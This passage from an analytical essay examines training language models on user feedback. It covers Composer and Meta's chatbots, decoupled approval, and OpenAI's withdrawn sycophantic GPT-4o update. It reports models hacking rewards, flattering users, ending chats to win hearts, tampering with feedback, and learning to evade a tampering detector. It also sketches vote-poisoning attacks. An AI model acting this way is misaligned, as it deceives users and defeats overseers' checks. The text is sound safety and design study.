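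Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere from data collection to the reward calculation. But they say it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will not put up with cheating, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the training setup.

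Their own examples only partly support this. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were presumably unhappy, but Cursor's software had discarded those examples. Cursor says it noticed the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, not complaints, and a company could track the editing rate just as well in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues are right that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but both hacks arose because it did not.

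The claim holds up best for failures that people notice quickly and react to in a way the software records. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read the customer database. The programmer keeps the edit and doesn't complain, so training rewards it. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but the break-in may happen a year later. User feedback also misses harm to other people and bad advice that the user is glad to get. In such cases real users are no better than simulated ones at catching the failure, and an annotator with security training and enough time would do better than either.

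Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, so users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should make feedback clearer but less frequent. It will not help with flaws hidden in the finished result.

### Learning from the next message

Composer's rewards reduce a user's reaction to a number. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to recover more of what the user wrote. They work with OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on people's own computers. They extract two kinds of signal from whatever immediately follows each of the agent's actions, such as the user's reply, the output of a command or an error message.

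The evaluative signal rates an action by what followed it. For example, a user who repeats a request is probably dissatisfied, while a passing test suggests success. A second language model, acting as judge, reads the action and what followed, and votes +1, −1 or 0. It votes several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward.

The directive signal concerns what the agent should have done. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns the message into a short hint. The training software adds the hint to the original prompt and recalculates the probability of each token in the model's earlier response. It then trains the model to respond without the hint more as it would with it. Many messages, such as "thanks", contain no correction and produce no hint.

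Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a simpler version without a separate judge. Let $p_i$ be the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token of its response when it had seen only the conversation up to that point. Let $q_i$ be the probability it gives to the same token once the user's next message is also in the context. Each token gets the score

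$$A_i = \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

A token's score is positive if the token becomes more likely once the model has seen the user's reaction, and negative if it becomes less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. With the complaint in the context, the words after "YES" become less likely, so training discourages them.

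A poor hint can change these probabilities greatly. Wang and colleagues therefore limit how much any one token can count, and choose the hint, from several candidates, that best fits what the model was already likely to write. They add the two signals in a single training objective.

They tested the system with three simulated users who shared one small model: a student doing homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher writing comments. Each user had a style preference that the opening message did not reveal. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the model's first response suited the user three times in a row. The combined method took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for verdicts alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two systems that stored notes in memory and left the weights unchanged took 14.5 and 14.9.

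When each simulated user had a separate model, the method's advantage over memory disappeared, at 15.0 sessions against 15.1 for both memory systems. This matters for isolation because it suggests that an assistant can learn one person's habits about as quickly without training on user feedback. The method also learned a questionable preference, the student's wish for homework that did not look AI-written, as readily as it learned the teacher's wish for friendly comments.

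Both methods learn from a single attempt at each task, which is usually all a real user will judge. In ordinary training, the agent can try the same task many times and compare the results. A poor rating from a user shows that one attempt failed, but it doesn't supply a better one. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this an exploration bottleneck. Its method saves a copy of the user's files, lets the agent make more attempts when the computer is idle, and has the model score them, using the user's one piece of feedback as a guide. This improved performance more than the alternatives tested, but most of the rewards then came from the model's own judgment.

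Tan and colleagues also simulated their users, as did Xia, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems*. That paper argues that a single number loses much of what people's replies reveal about their tastes. Much of the research on learning from users therefore relies on simulated users, even though advocates of this approach criticise them as a substitute for real ones.

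### What controlled comparisons show

Cursor's figures show that a product can improve by learning from its users, but not how much it would have improved if the same effort had gone into something else. To estimate how much a model loses by not learning from users, researchers have to train the same model with and without user feedback, keeping the rest of the process as similar as possible.

Jin and colleagues came close to this using WildChat and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In one comparison, the model rewrote unsatisfactory answers using the user's follow-up message, and they trained it to prefer the rewrite. A control version wrote new answers without seeing the follow-up. In the other comparison, a reward model ranked many candidate answers, either with or without a summary of the user's past conversations. The first column of results below comes from an AI judge that imitated individual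 users, and the other two come from standard instruction-following tests.

| Training | Imitated users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers, no user feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by user feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model without user history | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with user history | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

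User feedback made almost no difference on the standard tests, where rewriting answers without it produced about 96% of the gain. Feedback added more with the simulated users, where rewriting without it produced about 70% of the gain. The largest benefit was in personalisation, where the reward model given the user's history led by 8.3 points. Ten human participants preferred the models trained with user data to the original in 73% and 74% of comparisons, but they did not compare them with the versions trained without that data.

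Most of the benefit also depended on filtering the user feedback. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original answer, along with other low-quality data. Without this filtering, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5 on the test with imitated users, and from 17.7 to 3.3 on the standard tests.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They took conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write better answers, using either the user's complaint or only the original request. They then trained two small models on these answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the complaints helped in three of four cases and made no difference in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered scores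 in all four cases, and in the worst case the score was 31.8 instead of 51.7.

The researchers suggest that the models learned to infer preferences users hadn't stated, which is a disadvantage when a request already specifies everything. They also tried KTO using only whether the feedback was positive or negative, and got mixed results. Positive feedback was also unreliable. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for answering questions it should have refused.

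Some of the noise came from the tools, however. When GPT-4o-mini searched whole conversations for feedback, it found only 36% of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied directly in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They suspected that the feedback was good and the scoring was at fault. To test this, they planted errors in correct answers, for example by swapping a cause with its effect or removing a safety condition from a database command. Models then tried to improve the answers with or without feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

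They then selected the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. An AI judge comparing the two versions should always have chosen the corrected one, but for Gemini's answers it did so only 54.6% of the time, seemingly swayed by style. Judges did worst on errors that a similar model could not fix on its own. If this is right, AI judges are a poor replacement for users in the cases where users have most to add, and studies scored by AI judges, including Liu and colleagues' and most of Jin and colleagues', may understate the value of feedback.

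The planted errors are the best evidence for this, because the researchers knew what was wrong. But the feedback was also unusually good, since the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback on it. When the feedback said only that something was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, Gemini's improvement shrank from about 9 points to about 3. The gains looked larger on real conversations, where Gemini went from 70% to 89%. But that test measured whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, which favours an answer written with the complaint in view. The automatic verdicts on these conversations also agreed only weakly with a human checker's.

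Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. They expect their findings to hold in training, but fixing one answer for one person is easier than learning the right general lesson from it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The correction helps that user, but a model that learned from it might give everyone vegan pasta. The researchers had a model look for feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and only 48% of the feedback qualified.

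Training on real follow-up messages can nonetheless work. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied their token-by-token method to 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of their measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding. These scores only compare each model before and after training, so they don't show whether another kind of training would have achieved more.

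None of these experiments ran the fairest test, which would train two identical models on ratings of the same responses, one using paid annotators' ratings and the other using users' ratings. The trained models were also small, with roughly four to eight billion weights. Gemini's results suggest that larger models find more of their own mistakes, so user feedback may be less necessary for that purpose, but these models still have no access to what a user hasn't told them.

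### Where isolation would cost most

Developers seem to lose little by forgoing user feedback when a computer can check the result. In training, a model can attempt a programming task thousands of times, with tests checking each attempt. Error messages and command outputs also help. Wang and colleagues raised an agent's tool-use score from 0.19 to 0.25 by adding rewards for individual steps based on such outputs, with no user involved. Jin and colleagues raised a model's average on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8% by having simulated users point out mistakes in mathematics. But those problems had known answers, so a company could have checked the solutions directly.

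Isolation would probably also cause little loss on ordinary questions and instructions, where Jin and colleagues found a difference of about one point. The loss could be larger for personal taste, but memory can make up much of it.

Tab is a harder case. Tests can show that code runs, but not whether a programmer wanted a suggestion at that moment or will keep the edit. Similarly, the quality of a draft email or a summary for a meeting depends on a situation the annotator never sees. A company committed to isolation could pay people to use the model for their own work and train only on their reactions. This would keep the real stakes while letting the company choose and instruct the participants. The group would have to be large, though. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users who each contributed a few conversations than from ten users who supplied the same amount of data.

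Systems in areas such as health coaching and teaching may lose the most if they can't learn from users. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, explain that such systems often have no realistic simulator to practise in, and that people's needs and the technology change from one deployment to the next. A phone app that prompts people to exercise has to learn from their responses which prompts work. But experiments on users are also riskiest in these areas, since a badly chosen prompt can burden or harm someone, or lead them to delete the app. Gazi and colleagues want such systems to learn during use, and people to analyse the data and revise the system between deployments.

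## The case for partial separation, and how it would be built

Supporters of partial separation agree that users notice problems nobody else can see, but they don't think users' approval should decide what a model learns. A thumbs-down on a spreadsheet formula is good evidence that something went wrong but much weaker evidence of what the model should have done, since the user may have misread the answer, wanted something harmful or disliked being corrected. Supporters therefore want the company's staff to interpret the feedback. OpenAI took roughly this position after withdrawing its GPT-4o update. It called user feedback critical to its decisions but added that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

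Meta has run a product in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a language model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Much of the raw material for training comes from users' conversations, but the main reward comes from trained annotators' preferences.

### Who can read and write what

Security engineers often describe a system by listing what each part may read and what it may change. For partial separation, the list could look like this:

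| Component | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Serving system | Released weights | New entries in the feedback log |
| Feedback log | Nothing | Nothing (it only stores entries) |
| Quarantine | Feedback log | Queue for labelling |
| Independent labelling | Queue, with votes removed | Labelled examples |
| Reward model | Labelled examples | Scores for responses |
| Trainer | Scores and approved prompts | Candidate weights |
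| Release gate | Candidate weights and private tests | Released weights |
| Rollback | Archive of past releases | Released weights (earlier versions only) |

Users can write only to the feedback log, and no component both reads raw feedback and changes weights. Entries stay in quarantine while software and staff remove personal details, unsafe material, near-duplicates and suspicious bursts of votes. The wait helps because a coordinated campaign is easier to recognise after a week than after a minute, but it rules out a training loop as fast as Cursor's, which takes five hours.

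Meta's pipeline has a similar stage. Software filters conversations for privacy and safety, groups them by similarity and discards near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample. This cap stops popular characters from dominating, but it doesn't limit how much one person can contribute, so a company worried about attackers would also need a cap for each account.

Labelling matters most, because at this step someone other than the user decides which response is better. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, give some reason to think that changing the judge makes a difference. They had a language model grade how strongly each response agreed with the user. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable response from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. For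 moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points among people voting on the public website Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points among the annotators behind Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values.

The two groups rated different conversations, so the choice of raters may not explain the whole difference. Paying raters isn't enough to remove the preference for agreement either. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset comes from crowdworkers who chose responses as if they had written the requests themselves. Across all kinds of claims, they leaned towards agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena's voters did (10.6 points against 8.6). The qualities a company asks labellers to judge seem to matter as much as who the labellers are. Meta's annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and even labellers who are fully independent of users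 can reward something that isn't good for those users.

The release gate needs tests that the trainer cannot read, or training could fit the model to them. Nie and colleagues keep evaluation conversations separate from training conversations, and a new model must pass both automated evaluation and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. If a fault gets through, staff restore an earlier version, which took OpenAI about 24 hours for GPT-4o.

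### One honest rating and one hostile one

Suppose a user asks for a spreadsheet formula that counts working days. The formula fails on dates that put the day before the month, so the user clicks thumbs-down and writes "breaks with European dates". The serving system logs all of this. In quarantine, software removes the names in the spreadsheet and finds nothing suspicious, and the thumbs-down moves the conversation up the labelling queue. A labeller then receives the request with several new answers, tries each formula on dates in both formats and marks the ones that work. The reward model learns from those marks, the trainer uses its scores, and the next release may handle the dates correctly.

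The company used the vote only to choose which conversations to review, never as a reward. The written comment was more useful, and a design that hid it from the labeller would lose much of what Don-Yehiya and colleagues found valuable in feedback. A reasonable compromise is to show the labeller the comment as a claim to check. This still gives users a narrow way to influence the label, since a persuasive comment may mislead a hurried labeller.

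Suppose the attacker who uses votes to promote a software library this time has 200 accounts, which all ask similar questions about reading configuration files. All 200 conversations enter the log, but the similarity filter reduces them to a handful. If one reaches a labeller, the labeller doesn't see its vote. The labeller looks up the library, finds that almost nobody uses it and prefers an answer that recommends a standard one. The attack gives the next model some practice with configuration files but doesn't teach it to recommend the attacker's library.

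A better attacker would write a library that works well and hides its malicious code. The labeller might then honestly approve it, and the reward model would learn the wrong lesson. A test of software recommendations at the release gate might catch the problem. If not, the company would have to roll back the model after somebody discovered the malicious code, find every training example that came from the attacker's accounts and retrain without them. It could find them only if it had recorded which account each example came from. Companies that strip user IDs from training data for privacy lose that record, unless they replace each ID with a random code and store the key elsewhere. Rollback also can't remove the library from programs that people have already written.

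Some harmful feedback is easier to deal with. Users sometimes praise answers the model should have refused, as in a real conversation that Liu and colleagues reproduce. A labeller who judges those answers without seeing the praise has little reason to reward them.

### How much separation

The design above is one point on a scale. Google PAIR's *Feedback controls*, part of a guide for product designers, distinguishes between explicit feedback that a team reviews to change the product and explicit feedback that goes directly into the model as a signal. Training also allows options between these two.

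| Level | What a user can still influence |
|---|---|
| No use of user data | Nothing in training |
| Feedback for finding faults only | Which problems staff investigate |
| Users' prompts, independent rewards | Which situations the model practises on, and the text it sees in them |
| Feedback as one capped reward among several | All of the above, plus a limited push towards responses users approve of |
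| Feedback as the direct reward | Whatever their votes favour, on any prompt |

User feedback is easiest to defend against manipulation when it is used to find faults. Staff read complaints and write their own tests and training examples, so a false complaint mostly wastes their time. A large campaign of complaints could still draw their attention towards one kind of fault and away from others.

Using real prompts recovers much more, because it exposes the model to requests that annotators wouldn't think of. But a prompt taken from a conversation includes its earlier turns, and models copy what they see there. To reduce emojis, Nie and colleagues removed them from the text the reward model scored, so that emojis could no longer earn reward. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis in a response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, apparently because the training conversations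 were full of them. They now clean the prompts as well. An attacker could presumably exploit the same copying with something less visible than emojis.

Which prompts are used for training also changes what a model becomes good at. Nie and colleagues first chose prompts whose responses had the lowest average reward, expecting these to be the hardest. Role-play and romantic conversations appeared four times too often in that selection, and longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. The team then switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score.

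Capping feedback is harder than it sounds. Suppose the total reward for a response is

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{help}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{safe}} + w\,R_{\text{user}},$$

where each score lies between 0 and 1, and $w$ is the weight on predicted user approval. With $w = 0.1$, approval can add at most 0.1 to the total. If two responses are equally safe, approval cannot make up for a gap in helpfulness of more than about 0.14. But if the two are equal on both helpfulness and safety, approval decides between them however small $w$ is. A warm compliment at the end of a correct answer leaves the answer correct, so flattery often falls in exactly this gap.

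*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested these weights on Meta's AI chatbot, though with a separate set of prompts for each reward. The user score predicted whether a response would get a "love" reaction, which about one message in a thousand receives. A weight of 0.1 increased love reactions in a live test by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 increased them by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. People often send a heart when a conversation ends, so the models learned to end conversations. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one, where the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both models also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

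The lower weight avoided the obvious gaming, but Han and colleagues found it by trying several values, and a different signal or a stronger model might need a different weight. As a better safeguard, they suggest that future work train towards love reactions only where the helpfulness score is already high. Approval would then affect which good answers are favoured, but it could not make up for a bad answer.

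Nie and colleagues did not use such signals as a direct reward. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat or click thumbs-up, and concluded that reinforcement learning would exploit the flaws in both. Users rarely rate a clarifying question but do rate the answer that follows, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above questions. (Composer's reward had the opposite flaw, so Composer learned to ask too many.) Users also tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the signal favours flattery. Some types of conversation attract more positive ratings than others, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type without assessing quality. Meta used the two predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses, and trained its chat model to imitate the best ones. This puts its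 system between the third and fourth rows of the table.

### Rating an answer the user didn't get

Another way to keep some of the user's judgment is to change which response the user rates. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose this as a remedy for feedback tampering. Their method, decoupled approval, collects feedback on a different action from the one the system takes:

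1. In situation $s$, the model draws two actions independently from its own policy $\pi_\theta$. One is the action $a$ and the other is the query $k$.
2. The model carries out $a$, which leads to a new situation $s'$ and may distort later feedback by some amount $c_{s'}$.
3. A supervisor rates $k$. The true approval is $\delta(s,k)$, but the system records $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
4. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to the recorded rating. The action $a$ gets no credit or blame.

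The average change to the weights is then proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)\big].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k|s)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make $k$ more likely. The distortion separates into its own term because $a$ and $k$ were drawn independently. That term is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the directions cancel on average and only true approval remains.

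A hypothetical example shows both the benefit and the weakness. A user asks about a business plan, and the model answers honestly half the time and flatters the user the other half. The user's true approval would be 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.5 for the flattering one, but reading the flattering answer affects the rating the user then gives.

| What the user rates | Effect of reading flattery | Honest answer's average rating | Flattering answer's average rating |
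|---|---|---|---|
| The answer received | Adds 0.3 to any rating | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A separately drawn answer | Adds 0.3 to any rating | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| A separately drawn answer | Adds 0.3 to flattery, takes 0.3 from honesty | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Decoupling solves the problem in the second row, where flattery lifts every rating equally. In the third row, the flattering answer has convinced the user that the plan is good, so an answer pointing out the plan's flaw now looks wrong. Uesato and colleagues' proof assumes the distortion is the same whatever the supervisor is asked about, and they say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It seems especially unlikely to hold in conversation, because answers usually change what someone believes about the subject.

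One test of the method used a simulated 3D world where a program collects apples. The program's feedback was stored as the distance between two blocks, which the program could push. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tampering in 78% of episodes. Rating each action on its overall merits and ignoring any later reward reduced this to 18%, so most of the improvement came from that change. Adding decoupling reduced it to 6%, the same as for a program whose feedback came through a channel it couldn't touch. A program penalised by a tampering detector tampered in 84% of episodes, more than any of the others, because it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. A system that relies on the quarantine stage alone could fail in the same way.

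The approval in these experiments came from a network that was trained on the true rewards and could predict how good each action would be. A chatbot's user doesn't know how good an answer is if they never used it. Someone asked to rate a second piece of code would have to run it to find out whether it works. If they only read it, their rating isn't based on real consequences, which were the reason to ask users. Decoupling also doesn't protect against hostile users, because they distort the ratings themselves.

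Independent labelling can provide similar protection more simply, because a labeller who never saw the answer the user received cannot have been persuaded by it. Uesato and colleagues describe a related arrangement, in which a person rates each proposed action before the system carries it out, and call it impractical. It is much more practical for a chatbot that trains on logged prompts, because nobody is waiting for the answer.

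### Separate weights for each user

All of these designs assume that users share one model. A company could instead leave the shared weights frozen and train a personal adapter, a small set of additional weights, on each user's feedback. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers. If $B$ is only eight columns wide and $A$ eight rows high, together they contain about 65,000. The serving system loads a user's adapter when that user logs in.

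If an attacker trains their own adapter to recommend a malicious library, only the attacker gets the recommendation. Adapters can also be trained on the user's own computer, so the conversations never have to leave it. *LOCAL* (2026) describes a system that does this using corrections and follow-up questions.

Giving every user a private adapter is expensive, so developers have a reason to share components between users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared private adapters of 4.19 million numbers per user with a method that stores eight numbers per user, which adjust a set of shared components trained on other people's data. The smaller method scored better on every measure across six personalisation tasks. The paper also found that users' adapters had a lot in common, since a small set of directions learned from some users accounted for 54% to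 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. But an attacker who got poisoned data into the training of the shared components could affect everyone who uses them, even though each user's eight numbers are private.

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) describes a more restrictive approach, in which a fixed set of adapters is trained, each for a specified style of assistance, and a separate component chooses among them for each request. If a company built the set without user feedback, users could affect only which approved style they got.

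Confinement protects other users, but it may leave the person with the adapter worse off. In a shared model, feedback from people who reward flattery is outweighed by feedback from people who don't, unless the model learns to tell the two groups apart. *Targeted manipulation and deception emerge when optimizing*, a summary of experiments by Williams and colleagues, reports that their models learned to do this even when vulnerable users were only 2% of the population. A personal adapter is trained only on its own user's feedback, so if that user is vulnerable, the model can learn to flatter them without distinguishing them from anyone else, and no other feedback offsets theirs.

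Some indirect evidence supports this worry. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, although GPT 5.1 showed no increase. Both studies gave the models information about the user but did not train them on that user's approval. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which builds a reward model for each person, warns that an AI personalized this way will learn to say what its user most wants to hear. That seems likely, but a proper test would compare an adapter trained on one person's votes with a shared model trained on everyone's.

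Separate adapters also only partly contain hostile users, because someone who trains one to help write malware harms people who have never used the chatbot. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could gradually steer a personalised model towards unsafe behaviour, and that their training method cannot distinguish harmless from hostile feedback. A company would have to put every adapter through some kind of release gate, and there could be millions, each changing as its owner uses it. Stored memory matched separately trained models in Wang and colleagues' tests, so many products could probably avoid adapters.

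### Users can still choose the model

A company could build everything in the first table, then train 16 candidate models and release the one that users rate best in an A/B test. The ratings would not reach the trainer, but users would still influence which weights the company releases.

Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs*, a design guideline, recommends using feedback for decisions about deployment as well as for training. The amount of influence has a simple upper limit. Picking one of $N$ candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a choice among 16 conveys at most

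$$\log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits}.$$

A million thumbs votes could convey up to a million bits. If users can only choose among models the company has already made, and their choice conveys just four bits, an attacker can't use it to specify the name of a software library. None of those models will recommend the library unless something else in training taught it to.

But the four bits it takes to choose among 16 candidates are enough to choose the most flattering one. Suppose the candidates' ratings are normally distributed. The highest-rated of 16 will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with ratings, the winner will on average be about half a standard deviation more flattering than the average candidate, which would be hard to notice in a single release. If the company then develops the next 16 candidates from the winner, and they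 vary as much as before, flattery would rise by more than two and a half standard deviations over five releases, without anyone intending it. These numbers are only illustrative, and noisy ratings would slow the drift.

Frequent releases make the limit less reassuring. Choosing among 16 candidates at each of five launches a year conveys at most 20 bits a year. A five-hour cycle runs about 1,750 times a year, so even one yes-or-no decision per cycle, based on user behaviour, could convey 1,750 bits. In Krueger and colleagues' simple tests, when selection happened more often, learners were also more likely to sacrifice present accuracy for easier predictions later.

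A company may select parts of its training recipe in this way, as well as finished models. Nie and colleagues ran week-long A/B tests on each model update and on promising changes to the recipe, typically giving 10% of traffic to each version. They judged success by how many people used the characters and how much. In one test, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm did better, so they adopted it. In another, prompts from the latest model's conversations increased the depth of engagement by 10.6% compared with older prompts. Choices like these carry over into later versions. Annotators supplied most of the reward, but users' behaviour helped determine how Meta trained the model, and the aim throughout was engagement.

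User preferences can influence which models are released even without a live test. Han and colleagues found that the average score from their love-reaction model correlated at 0.95 with changes in love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They propose using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This takes less work than an A/B test, but every future model would have to satisfy the tastes of past users.

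If a company gave up A/B tests, it would lose a good way to discover that a model is slow, crashes or confuses people. It could keep most of that benefit by using annotators and private tests to choose a single candidate, then using the live test only to decide whether to reject it. User behaviour would then convey at most one bit of information per launch. Attackers with enough accounts in the test could still get a good model rejected, but everyone would then keep using the old one.

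## Does user approval track what is good for users?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in an A/B test, but the company withdrew it because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. This is the best-known reason to doubt that users' approval is a good guide to their interests. Meta has run a more controlled experiment on training with users' reactions, and other researchers have tested how agreeable advice affects people.

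### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the reward based on thumbs votes and other new ways of using feedback and memory. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A new reward for pleasing answers can have this effect even if the primary signal isn't turned down, because it can outweigh a small advantage that honest answers had before.

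*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose the version of ChatGPT it released. OpenAI used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow many candidates to a handful, then tried those on some of its users. One candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Users' approval influenced the release twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to pick HH.

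The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated people in over-the-top language. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed a few testers' impressions against good scores and happy users, and decided to launch HH.

Users complained immediately. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday the company had decided to reverse it. So users also exposed the fault, which OpenAI's own tests had missed.

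### How much was due to the votes?

OpenAI publicly attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific finding from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure sycophancy in every version. Neither of its two accounts includes such a comparison. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

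User votes may not fully explain ChatGPT's sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI restored in place of HH. OpenAI said it added the thumbs reward in April, so that reward cannot explain the earlier flattery, although OpenAI may have used votes in other ways before. Paid annotation may have contributed too, since the crowdworkers in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis also leaned towards agreement.

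The case is better evidence about testing than about training. The model scored higher on user preference and daily return rates while behaving in ways that its maker judged harmful. We still don't know how much of that behaviour came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

### What OpenAI did next

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект починає сперечатися з людьми* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured sycophantic answers at 14.5% for GPT-4o and under 6% for GPT-5 in targeted tests. It also reports OpenAI's finding that, in actual use, sycophantic answers fell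 by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

These figures suggest that companies can reduce sycophancy considerably once they measure it directly. But some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a memo linked to his announcement set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

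Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals", and interprets this as a push for more engagement, and perhaps more sycophancy. The phrase alone doesn't establish that, since a company could also use such signals to find faults in its models.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, now criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under the same passage, the model should consider what a person might think after reflection, such as whether they would regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its own prediction as the person's decision. These rules for the model's behaviour don't show how much weight OpenAI gives user votes in training, or return visits in choosing what to release.

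### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of approval, because their three models differed only in how much weight training gave to love reactions, or hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether new users came back. Users whose first-day feedback had a ten-percentage-point larger share of hearts had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Odds 8% higher than even correspond to about a 52% chance of returning. People who already enjoy talking to chatbots may be more likely both to send hearts and to return, so the correlation doesn't show that pleasing answers bring people back.

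Because hearts are rare, Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million responses in which they raised the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%. They then trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. They counted every response without one as a negative example, although most satisfied users never react. Given one response with a heart and one without, the reward model would score the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

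The researchers then trained three versions of a chat model with 70 billion weights, each in a different way, and assigned users to the versions at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts (95% interval) | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
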